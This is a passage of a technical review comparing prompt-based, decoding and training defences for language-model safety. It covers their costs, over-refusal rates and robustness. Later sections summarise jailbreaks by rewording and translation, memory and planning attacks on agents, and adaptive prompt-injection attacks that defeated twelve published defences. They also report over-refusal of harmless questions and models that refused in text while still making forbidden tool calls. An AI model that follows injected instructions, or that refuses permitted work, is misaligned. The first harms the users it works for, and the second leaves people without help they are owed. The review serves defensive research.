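With Self-Reminder, Llama refused 55 harmless questions instead of 20, and Qwen refused 12 instead of 6. Llama's utility score hardly changed, either because its other answers improved or because the judge gave polite refusals some credit. An operator who looked only at utility would miss the extra refusals.

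SafeDecoding barely affected utility on Llama but lowered it by 19 points on Qwen. It also made Qwen more than twice as fast, because the model skipped almost all of its reasoning. Faster responses and lower token use can therefore be signs of damage. Prompt Guard, which refused every harmless question, used 139 tokens per request on Qwen, compared with 2,286 without a defence.

When Mia and colleagues weighted security, utility and efficiency equally, using no defence ranked third on Qwen and second on Llama. But they measured security in that ranking only with plain harmful requests, and an undefended model would probably have ranked lower if they had included jailbreaks.

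### Delay

SmoothLLM increased the time per request from 72 to 825 seconds on Qwen and from 14 to 59 seconds on Llama. Each total includes about nine seconds in which the agent decided whether to use a tool. Excluding that step, SmoothLLM multiplied the answering time by about 13 on Qwen and 12 on Llama. It added more seconds on Qwen because Qwen's long reasoning made each extra answer much slower.

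Lengthening the prompt adds much less delay than generating more tokens, because a model can process many prompt tokens at once but has to generate tokens one at a time. On Llama, a prompt that puts safety ahead of helpfulness raised the average number of tokens from 298 to 1,035, but the time only from 13.6 to 14.3 seconds. RPO is an exception, taking 150 seconds on Llama. Its suffix comes from a search done in advance, so it should add little delay, and the long time may be due to how the researchers implemented it.

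The token counts are less reliable than the times. SmoothLLM's count on Llama was only 372, which probably leaves out most of the extra answers. On Qwen, Self Eval and Self-Reminder have the same token counts, 2,281.00 in total and 1,059.25 for reasoning, although their times differ. One row is probably a copying error, so the true token count for at least one of these defences is unknown.

Some decoders save time. SSD uses a small safety-trained model to draft tokens for a large one. In tests by its developers, Wang and colleagues, it cut the time per token by 8% on Vicuna-7B and by 29% on Llama-2-13b. But they compared it with ordinary decoding, and drafting with a small model can save time without any safety method. On Llama-2-13b, SSD also lowered the GSM8K mathematics score from 32.3% to 26.5%, while SafeDecoding lowered it only to 31.5%. On Vicuna, the score was 24.6% with no defence,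 and SSD lowered it to 22.4% while SafeDecoding lowered it to 15.5%.

### The bill for a training run

Latif and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of what one training run cost. Their method, ESPG, tries small random changes to a model's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that score best. They used it on VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model with 3.09 billion parameters. The training set had only 30 prompts, but the run generated 90,000 answers with a total of 59.8 million tokens. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so the total was

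$$59.8\times10^{6}\;\times\;2\;\times\;3.09\times10^{9}\;\approx\;3.7\times10^{17}\ \text{operations}$$

For comparison, they trained the same model with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. That run used 1,000 prompts and generated only 19,200 answers, but it needed more computation, about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Besides generating answers, GRPO computes weight updates and compares the model with its original version, so it uses about ten operations per parameter for each token. The run took 5.7 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

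These totals leave out the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored the answers during training. For harmful requests, it graded the reasoning and the final answer separately. Half of ESPG's prompts were harmful, so 90,000 answers would need about 135,000 judge calls. The totals also leave out reading the prompts, checking progress and earlier runs, including two shorter ones that had no measurable effect. However, the ESPG model that Latif and colleagues tested came from halfway through the run. Stopping there would have halved ESPG's total, but they could only identify the best stopping point by training past it.

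The compute required varies widely with the method and the size of the model. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own safe answers once and then trained it on them. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this took about three hours on two GPUs, compared with 21 hours for GRPO. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 for 500 steps on 1,024 processors.

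### When training becomes cheaper than a prompt

Suppose an operator could make VibeThinker-3B equally safe with ESPG or with a 300-token safety prompt. Reading the prompt takes 300 × 2 × 3.09 × 10⁹ operations, or about 1.85 × 10¹², for every request. The number of requests at which the prompt has cost as much as the training is

$$n=\frac{3.7\times10^{17}}{1.85\times10^{12}}\approx 200{,}000$$

ESPG and the prompt both use two operations per parameter for each token, so the model's size cancels out. The result is 59.8 million training tokens divided by 300 prompt tokens.

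Prompt caching, which stores the processed prompt for reuse, greatly reduces the computation a prompt adds. The model still has to attend to the stored tokens as it reads the question and writes the answer. VibeThinker-3B has 36 layers, each working with vectors of 2,048 numbers, so attending to one stored token takes about 36 × 4 × 2,048, or 295,000, operations for every new token. With 300 stored tokens and 1,000 new ones, that comes to 8.8 × 10¹⁰ operations, about 5% of what reading the prompt again would take.

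The judge's computation could matter just as much. Claude Opus 4.8's parameter count is not public, but a judge with 30 billion parameters would need about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations to process 600 tokens in each of the 135,000 calls, 13 times as many operations as the training.

| Assumptions | Requests at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|
| Training stops halfway, no caching | 100,000 |
| Full training run, no caching | 200,000 |
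| Full run and judge, no caching | 2.8 million |
| Full run, cached prompt | 4.2 million |
| Full run and judge, cached prompt | 59 million |

An operator with 1,000 requests a day would reach 200,000 requests in under seven months, but reaching 4.2 million would take more than eleven years. The operator would probably have replaced the model long before then. The new model would have to be trained again for safety, while the old prompt might need only testing and some rewriting.

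Best-of-N takes much more compute than a prompt. Best-of-16 generates fifteen extra answers per request, and caching the prompt doesn't avoid that work. If those answers were as long as the ones in ESPG's training, the extra answers for 6,000 requests would take as much compute to generate as the 90,000 training answers.

A safety prompt's effect on answer length could matter more than the computation needed to read the prompt. If the prompt made the average answer 300 tokens shorter, it would save about as much computation as reading it takes, even without caching. If it made the model reason for another 1,000 tokens, caching the prompt would save comparatively little.

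### Abilities lost in training

Researchers call the loss of ability from safety training a "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also includes in this tax the difficulty of fitting a safety method into an existing training process. Estimates of the lost ability range from none to nearly everything a model could do on some tests.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest losses in accuracy in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They updated all the weights of s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, using three published safety datasets. The share of safe answers rose from 38% to at least 98%, but average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%. On one set of mathematics problems, training on short, direct refusals cut accuracy from 81.4% to 10.2%.

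Xie and colleagues suspected that the training text was too unlike the model's own writing. When the model first rewrote the text in its own words, average accuracy after training was between 42.3% and 48.7%, and safety was similar. This supports their explanation, although much of the loss remained. The absolute scores need some caution because answers were limited to 5,000 tokens, including reasoning, so a model that reasoned past the limit could fail a question it was able to solve.

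Changing fewer weights can also reduce the loss. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here α sets the size of the change and the rank r limits its complexity. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 1 adjusts 8,192. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that rank 1 was enough to make three reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, with little loss in mathematics, science or coding. LoRA's advantage disappeared when they tried to preserve a model's ability to follow instructions instead of its reasoning.

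Their tests covered safety and reasoning but not over-refusal, which can make a model much less useful even if it keeps its mathematical ability. Lee and colleagues used LoRA to train two of the same models on the same kind of data (harmful requests paired with refusals). Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 43.6% in one model and from 0.4% to 50.0% in the other.

A small safety tax may also mean that the training had little effect. Two teams measured the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before and after training on the STAR-1 safety dataset. The table reports the model's harmful answers on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and its over-refusal on XSTest. The ability scores are averages over different tests.

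| Test by | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 47.9% → 1.0% | 3.0% → 30.0% | 65.5% → 61.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | 63.6% → 47.9% | 1.2% → 2.4% | 69.2% → 68.2% |

Lee and colleagues trained with LoRA, which probably changed the model less. Their model lost less ability and refused fewer harmless questions, but it was far less safe. These drawbacks are comparable only between methods that reach a similar level of safety.

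Some methods improved safety with little or no loss of accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe reduced harmful answers on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 38.2% to 9.6%, and average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. ESPG lowered VibeThinker-3B's accuracy on 200 mathematics problems only from 93.0% to 92.5%, while GRPO lowered it to 88.0%.

Sun and colleagues tried to prevent the loss during training itself. At each step, they computed one direction of change that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflicted, they removed the conflicting part of the safety direction:

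$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

In an example with two weights, let the safety direction g_s be (−1, 2) and the reasoning direction g_r be (1, 0). Their dot product is −1, and because it is negative, the safety direction is corrected to (0, 2), which no longer undoes the improvement in reasoning. This guarantee is only approximate because real training steps are not infinitely small. Average ability rose slightly on two models but fell from 65.5% to 64.8% on the 7-billion-parameter model, where a coding score fell by six points.

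Their method still raised average over-refusal across three tests from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training data limited over-refusal to 22.3%, but the average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

### Answers that help less without refusing

Refusal counts miss cases where a model answers but leaves out something useful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for such cases in four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They copied each model and altered the copy's weights to remove a direction associated with refusal. A judge then compared both versions' answers to harmless questions that sounded sensitive, and the researchers counted how often the altered copy was more helpful.

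On two of the three question sets, the original models refused only slightly more often than the altered copies, a difference too small to explain how often the judge preferred the copies. When both models answered, their answers differed mainly in how practical and complete they were. In most cases, models lost more helpfulness in the other five languages tested than in English. In Chinese, safety improved about as much as in English, but most models lost more helpfulness.

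The altered copies only approximate models without safety training, because removing one direction doesn't undo all the effects of that training. The measure also shows how often an answer was worse, but not by how much. The same kind of comparison would be useful for prompts and decoders, which can also make answers less detailed without causing a refusal.

### Who can use each route

A customer of a closed model can usually use only prompts, self-correction and best-of-N, and pays for any extra tokens on every request. Fine-tuning is available only if the provider sells it.

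Anyone with a model's weights can use any of these methods, though SSD also needs a small safety-trained model with the same vocabulary as the large one. Fine-tuning a small model may take only a few hours on two GPUs, and downloading a version that someone else has already made safer avoids the training.

A developer can spread the cost of training over every customer. A thousand customers sending 200 requests each would together reach the 200,000 in the uncached example, though no single customer would have had reason to pay for the training. But the developer has to choose one level of caution for all of them, while each customer can adjust a prompt to suit a children's tutor or a hospital.

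## Does the safety last when the inputs or the setting change?

An operator might test a safety prompt for an AI tutor for children on short questions in English. Children using the tutor then word their questions in unexpected ways, switch languages and keep a conversation going for an hour. The operator might later connect the tutor to the school's records, or fine-tune the model on new lessons. All of these are distribution shifts. Researchers have mostly tested whether safety training still works when requests are reworded or in other languages, and whether prompts still work in long conversations. Direct comparisons of the two methods are therefore rare, and the closest are tests in which models use tools.

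### Rewording

Latif and colleagues tested released models on SORRY-Bench requests reworded in 20 styles: six changes to the writing, five forms of persuasion, four ciphers and five translations. SORRY-Bench's own judge measured compliance, the share of requests the models fulfilled. The last row shows VibeThinker-3B after ESPG safety training.

| Model | Original wording | Average of 20 styles | Most effective style |
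|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 13.4% | 26.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 21.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 32.8% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 44.4% | 94.4% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 38.5% | 29.0% | 58.8% |
| VibeThinker-3B with ESPG | 19.0% | 14.3% | 23.4% |

One form of persuasion raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's compliance with harmful requests from 13.1% to 91.5%. The model had learned to refuse most of these requests in their usual wording, but that training did not carry over when the requests were reworded. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, had a milder form of the same weakness.

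The 91.5% is the highest of 20 measured rates, not a typical one. If 1% of harmful requests came in that style and the rest in the original wording, overall compliance would be 13.9%. But an attacker can try all the styles and keep the most effective one. The highest of 20 measurements tends to be inflated by chance, but chance explains very little of the 91.5%. If every style had a true rate of 32.8%, the highest measured rate would probably be about 37%.

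The average also gives every style equal weight, so it isn't a typical rate. Qwen2.5-1.5B's compliance averaged 82.8% for persuasion, 24.1% for changes in writing, 18.3% for translation and 1.4% for ciphers. The cipher figure is weak evidence of refusal, since a model that can't read the cipher gets the same score as one that refuses.

Filters outside the model may explain some of GPT-5.5's low rates. In the main audit, the provider blocked or the model returned an empty reply to about a fifth of its SORRY-Bench requests, and Latif and colleagues counted these as safe. The ESPG result is better evidence that training can generalise across wordings, because that run used only 15 harmful requests. But the scores for the original wording may come from different generation or judging settings, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

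The audit covered only safety that came from training. For prompts and decoders, the nearest equivalent is Mia and colleagues' test of nine jailbreaks. Self-Reminder and SafeProbing did well in that test, but both were added to Llama 3.1's own safety training, so the test doesn't show how well either would work without it.

Trained safety was less sensitive to the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely as it rises. For the supervised checkpoint of OLMo 3 Instruct, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% at temperatures up to 1.0. It rose to 8.3% at 1.3, and at 1.6 the output broke down altogether.

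### Other languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The share of requests that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in such languages, even when the user was not trying to cause harm.

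Results for newer models are mixed. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, the five translation styles lowered Claude Opus 4.8's average compliance from 23.2% to 7.1% but raised Llama-3.2-3B's from 33.6% to 41.3%. A translation program turned the answers back into English before the judge saw them, so a poor answer or a garbled translation could be judged safe. The low rates are so far only weak evidence that the old problem is gone.

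One explanation is that models learn to recognise harm mainly in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal representations of harmful requests and found that those in a low-resource language resembled each other but had little connection to the English ones. This evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with the remedy in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which fills templates with translated and culturally adapted terms to produce safety training data in many languages.

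A safety prompt may not avoid the problem, because the model must still recognise the harm and follow the instruction. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites a 2024 finding that models also follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. It also describes tests in 12 Indian languages where requiring answers in a fixed data format increased refusals but did not prevent jailbreaks. Those were not safety prompts, so the tests are only weak evidence that a model can refuse more often without being safer.

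Decoding methods could also become less safe in other languages. SafeProbing, for example, depends on the exact wording of an English test phrase. An operator would need to choose a new phrase and cut-off for each language, or show that the English ones still work. The cross-language results above concern safety fine-tuning, so they don't show which approach loses the most safety.

### Longer conversations

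A system prompt sits at the start of a conversation, and the text after it keeps growing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Li's team suggested that the cause was attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 300-token prompt would get 30% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 3% in a 10,000-token one. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but a longer conversation still gives them more text to attend to besides the prompt.

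*SEQUOR* (2026) measured the decline over longer conversations, using constraints from real conversations, such as rules about style, language or format. Models followed the constraints less well as the conversation went on, even when there was only one, given in the first turn. When users added or replaced constraints at arbitrary points, accuracy fell by an average of 27% from the first turn to the last. Accuracy tended to recover when new constraints replaced the old ones, which suggests that models follow recent instructions more reliably than older ones.

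Models can break constraints without forgetting them. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models broke constraints in the original brief even though the conversations lasted only six turns and filled at most 6.3% of the text the models could take in. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) also distinguishes recalling a constraint from complying with it. An operator therefore can't check that a safety prompt is still working by asking the model to repeat it.

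Repeating the instruction often helps. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating it at the end of the prompt in many cases restores compliance to 90–100%. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B began to exceed a word limit on the second turn, and a reminder on the fourth turn corrected it. A 100-token reminder on every turn would add only 5,000 tokens over 50 turns.

Steering without a prompt can also fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) steers a model towards a chosen concept and was trained on single-turn answers. Over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation, it scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked separately. A version also trained on longer conversations scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while the original fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn. Training on conversations of the right length therefore seems to matter.

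These experiments measured style, format and topic, not refusals. A safety-tuned model might still refuse harmful requests after the prompt stops working. A prompted base model has no trained refusals to fall back on, which is a concern because URIAL's quality drops on the second turn. To measure how long either kind of safety lasts over 50 turns, a test would need to include harmful requests late in the conversation.

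### When the model can act

A model with tools can do harm through a tool call, a structured command that makes other software look up a record or send a payment. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals in chat carry over to such calls. They wrote matching versions of each request for chat and for tool use, in finance, healthcare, education and law. Twenty fixed rules decided whether a call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or skipped an authorisation. Their main measure is

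$$\Delta=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but with tools it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, so Δ was 52%. Δ was 29% for Mistral-7B and between 10% and 23% for the other three models. Larger models didn't always do better. Δ was 23% for Llama-3.1-70B but 10% for the 7-billion-parameter Command R.

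A safety prompt helped every model, but by very different amounts. Compared with a neutral system prompt, it cut Δ from 25% to 3% on Gemma-3-27B, from 37% to 11% on Llama-3.1-70B, from 63% to 39% on Qwen3-14B, and only from 25% to 23% on Mistral-7B.

Gupta and colleagues also tried activation steering on the same models. For each model, they found the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. In four of the five models, activations lay less far along this direction when tools were available, which suggested that steering them back might help. On Mistral, mild steering lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use, which is more than the prompt achieved on that model. But removing nearly all unsafe calls on Mistral or Llama also removed 87–90% of harmless ones. On Gemma, the strongest steering that still gave coherent output cut unsafe calls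 from 12% to 4% and reduced harmless calls by 82%. Steering mostly made the models less likely to act at all, and when they did act, their calls were usually still unsafe.

Larger models have the same problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of February 2026 in six regulated fields. Every system prompt described the model's role and told it to use the available tools. One version added three sentences of instructions to check authorisation, protect personal data and explain any refusal. Another encouraged the model to call tools freely. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each model attempted at least one forbidden call.

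| Model | Neutral prompt | With safety wording | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |

The three sentences reduced forbidden calls on every model, which is strong evidence that prompts matter for agents. But the table also shows that depending on them is risky. If an operator left them out, GPT-5.2's rate of forbidden calls would rise from 27% to 69%, while Claude's would rise only from 5% to 20%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's safety comes mostly from training and that much of GPT-5.2's depends on the prompt.

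Claude's lead needs careful interpretation, though, because it made no tool calls in 74% of its conversations under the neutral prompt. Among conversations with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden ones only 11–24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd improvement with encouragement also came from making fewer calls of every kind. The scoring was also strict, since in four of the six fields any call to a tool that accessed sensitive data counted as forbidden.

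A written refusal doesn't prove that the model held back. Even with the safety wording, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases, about 5% of the total, where the model refused in its final answer but had attempted a forbidden call. Some of those refusals might have come only after the model saw the data. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) looked for refusals in the same turn as the call, which rules out that explanation for many of its own cases. It found them alongside 33.6% of the harmful calls that models made.

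The same paper tested whether more training on written refusals would also stop the calls. The extra training stopped them for three combinations of model and training recipe and did not harm the behaviour tested on harmless requests. However, the recipe did not transfer cleanly to every model, and each result comes from a single training run. Developers who want safe tool use probably need to train and test on tool calls directly.

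### Safe answers from unsafe agents

Agents with plans and memory have more places where a defence can fail. Mia and colleagues tested several defences against each of three attacks on an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attackers could send input but not see the model's weights. One attack, TRACE, targets the agent's planning, and another, MINJA, plants harmful material in its memory.

| Condition | Harmful final answers | Unsafe planning or memory | Time per task |
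|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, no defence | 11.5% | 91.5% (planning) | 122 s |
| TRACE, Self-Reminder | 11.5% | 89.4% (planning) | 122 s |
| TRACE, self-evaluation | 0% | 93.6% (planning) | 503 s |
| MINJA, no defence | 17.3% | 93.2% (memory) | 33 s |
| MINJA, Self-Reminder | 5.8% | 93.6% (memory) | 31 s |
| MINJA, self-evaluation | 0% | 95.7% (memory) | 104 s |

Self-evaluation stopped every harmful final answer, but almost all of the plans and memories were still unsafe. A check on the final answer can't undo what the agent has already planned, stored or sent to a tool. Unsafe memories are the more lasting problem because the agent may retrieve them during a later task, when the user's request is harmless.

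Self-evaluation probably didn't make planning worse, because the two planning rates differ by only one case (43 and 44 of 47). The final-answer rates fit a set of 52 tasks, so 11.5% is six harmful answers, one fewer than an undefended agent gave when it wasn't under attack. TRACE therefore looked harmless when judged by its final answers, even though nearly all of its plans were unsafe.

The study tested one safety-trained model with added defences. It doesn't show whether further safety training would have made the plans and memories safer.

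### Further fine-tuning

Further training can also weaken a model's safety training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) safety-trained base models, then trained them further on harmless data. They compared stock refusals with "natural" ones that explain what is wrong with the specific request. The table gives the share of harmful answers on AdvBench.

| Model and safety data | Type of refusal | After safety training | After further harmless training |
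|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | Stock | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | Natural | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B, SORRY-Bench | Stock | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, SORRY-Bench | Natural | 10.5% | 70.1% |

The safety losses were large in every case. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stock refusal is easy to lose because it has little connection to the request. In one of their tests, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. Models trained on natural refusals ended up safer, but mostly because they started safer. On Qwen, the share of harmful responses rose by 30 percentage points with natural refusals and 26 with stock ones.

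The amount of later training matters, and the training objective may matter too. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on four subjects, including school mathematics. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, jailbreaks worked about equally well for all six objectives. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, attack success differed by objective and had risen fastest with ordinary supervised training and DPO. ORPO, which adds a preference between good and bad answers to supervised training, did best. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, five jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time on average against Llama-3.1-8B trained with ORPO.

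That safety came with lower accuracy, as the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the problems. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will learn to behave badly only when asked. With this method, the model solved 73.5% of the problems and had an attack success rate of 9.3%.

The case for choosing one objective over another is weaker than these figures suggest. Averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, attack success was 8.5% for supervised training, 10.1% for inoculation prompting and 11.5% for training with a KL penalty, which was meant to limit the damage. On the other three subjects, all six averages were between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the differences were within the margin of error. An average can hide a difference that appears late in training, but ORPO and DPO also had unsafe answers among their bad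 examples, so they got safety information that plain supervised training did not.

Trained safety doesn't always fade this much. In the *InferAligner* experiments, models that started from LLaMA 2 Chat still resisted nearly all jailbreaks after specialist training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found something similar for agents. The tasks were mostly legitimate but risky, such as freeing space on a full disk without deleting important files. Plaut trained four open models for safety with DPO and then trained them for helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that lasted is

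$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

where S is the safety score, from 0 to 3. If helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.0, safety training alone 2.0, and both in sequence 1.84, persistence would be 84%. That is the figure Plaut found on average.

The experiment's design probably helped the safety training last, because DPO discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, and in the second stage that starting point was the safety-trained model. Before Plaut trained them, the released models scored poorly on safety because their developers' safety training for chat had not carried over to these tasks. Safety training on the tasks themselves mostly lasted, but it made the agents less helpful, and no order of training produced a model that was both safe and helpful.

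A prompt or decoding rule stays in place when the weights change, but it may lose its effect. A prompt works only if the model follows it, a steering direction computed from the old weights may not suit the new ones, and a decoder that promotes refusals works only if the model assigns them reasonable probability. SafeDecoding ran into this last problem on Dolphin, the "uncensored" version of Llama 2. Dolphin is an extreme case, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably do less damage. Testing the same prompt and decoder before and after harmless fine-tuning would show whether it does, and the experiment would take little compute.

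### When the safety prompt is missing

People who download a model's weights don't have to use the developer's system prompt or decoder, so Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B using ESPG with a safety prompt, then tested it without one. They sampled eight answers to each of 200 harmful requests. The training lowered the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, so some of the safer behaviour had become part of the weights.

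GRPO, the comparison method, lowered it only to 15.2%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Yet the GRPO model had earned the highest average reward during training, when the safety prompt was present. It may have learned to behave safely only with the prompt. The comparison can't establish this, because the two methods trained on different requests and the final test also used different generation settings. Still, it shows that good scores with a safety prompt can disappear without it, even after the developer has changed the weights.

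## Does the safety last against an attacker who adapts to it?

Reworded requests, long conversations and later fine-tuning can weaken a defence without anyone intending it. An attacker looks for weaknesses on purpose, so a defence's average score on known attacks matters less than how it performs on the worst input the attacker can find.

Google's tests of Gemini show how far apart those two scores can be. The tests used indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to ignore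 injected instructions. The researchers then optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The best attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time when the agent was reading an email and 94.6% when it was reading a calendar event, and each took 2,160 queries to find.

Developers usually build a defence with known attacks in mind, so testing it on those attacks is likely to show it at its strongest. The 18% correctly measured how Gemini 2.5 handled old attacks, but it did not predict the 94.6%.

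### What the attacker can see and spend

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could see, what the attacker knew about the defence, and how many attempts the test allowed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker with logits can send inputs and see the raw token scores. An attacker with output-only access sees only the finished text. White-box access is realistic for any model whose weights are public, while customers of a closed model often see only its output.

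Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as is conventional in computer security. This knowledge can make a large difference. MELON, one of the defences they tested, looks for injected instructions by running the model a second time without the user's request. Their automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time without being told about the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

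An attacker can also succeed by trying many times. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents for prizes. When the agent was GPT-5 Mini with a prompt-based defence called Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2–0.3% of submissions worked. At 0.3% per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Results also depend on which cases the researchers choose. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses 40 cases selected because an attack can succeed in them, so its test is harder than one on a random sample.

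Adaptive attacks are sometimes weaker than non-adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues tried three attack methods against eight defences on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks optimised against the undefended model worked better than attacks optimised against the defended one. They suspect that the defended model gave the search poor feedback without being any safer. It is therefore better to report results for both kinds of attack and judge the defence by the higher success rate.

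### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published their evaluation of twelve defences in October 2025. For each defence, they chose the attack they expected to work best. An automated search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning had 32 sessions of five attempts at each request. In the table, AgentDojo is a set of agent tasks with injected instructions.

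| Type | Defence | Test | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Optimised prompt (RPO) | HarmBench | 96–98% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | AgentDojo | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Making the model print a set phrase | 100% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | AgentDojo | Above 90% |
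| Filter | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | AgentDojo | 76–95% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Switching the model to another task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With these prompts, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% partly reflects training, because it comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained to resist injections. Without the prompt, the fixed attacks succeeded against that model 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attacks' success rate only from 30% to 28%.

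Training on fixed attacks did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert the internal activations that lead to harmful answers, failed every time. Meta SecAlign did slow the attacker down a little, but successful searches still needed very few queries, with a median of 37 compared with 14 for ordinary Llama-3.3.

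These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and the definitions of success differ. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a particular phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers had to elicit harmful help from the model. On AgentDojo, the search always succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3, so a safety prompt that lowers the rate to 95–99% barely helps. PIGuard did better than the other filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

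GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. AgentDojo's fixed attacks never worked on it, and the search succeeded 75% of the time without an added defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may therefore have helped against the search on this model, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompts add no robustness. Spotlighting would not have stopped a determined group of people. The search and the contest shared 29 scenarios, including some with GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded in 69% of those 29, and at least one contestant succeeded in every one.

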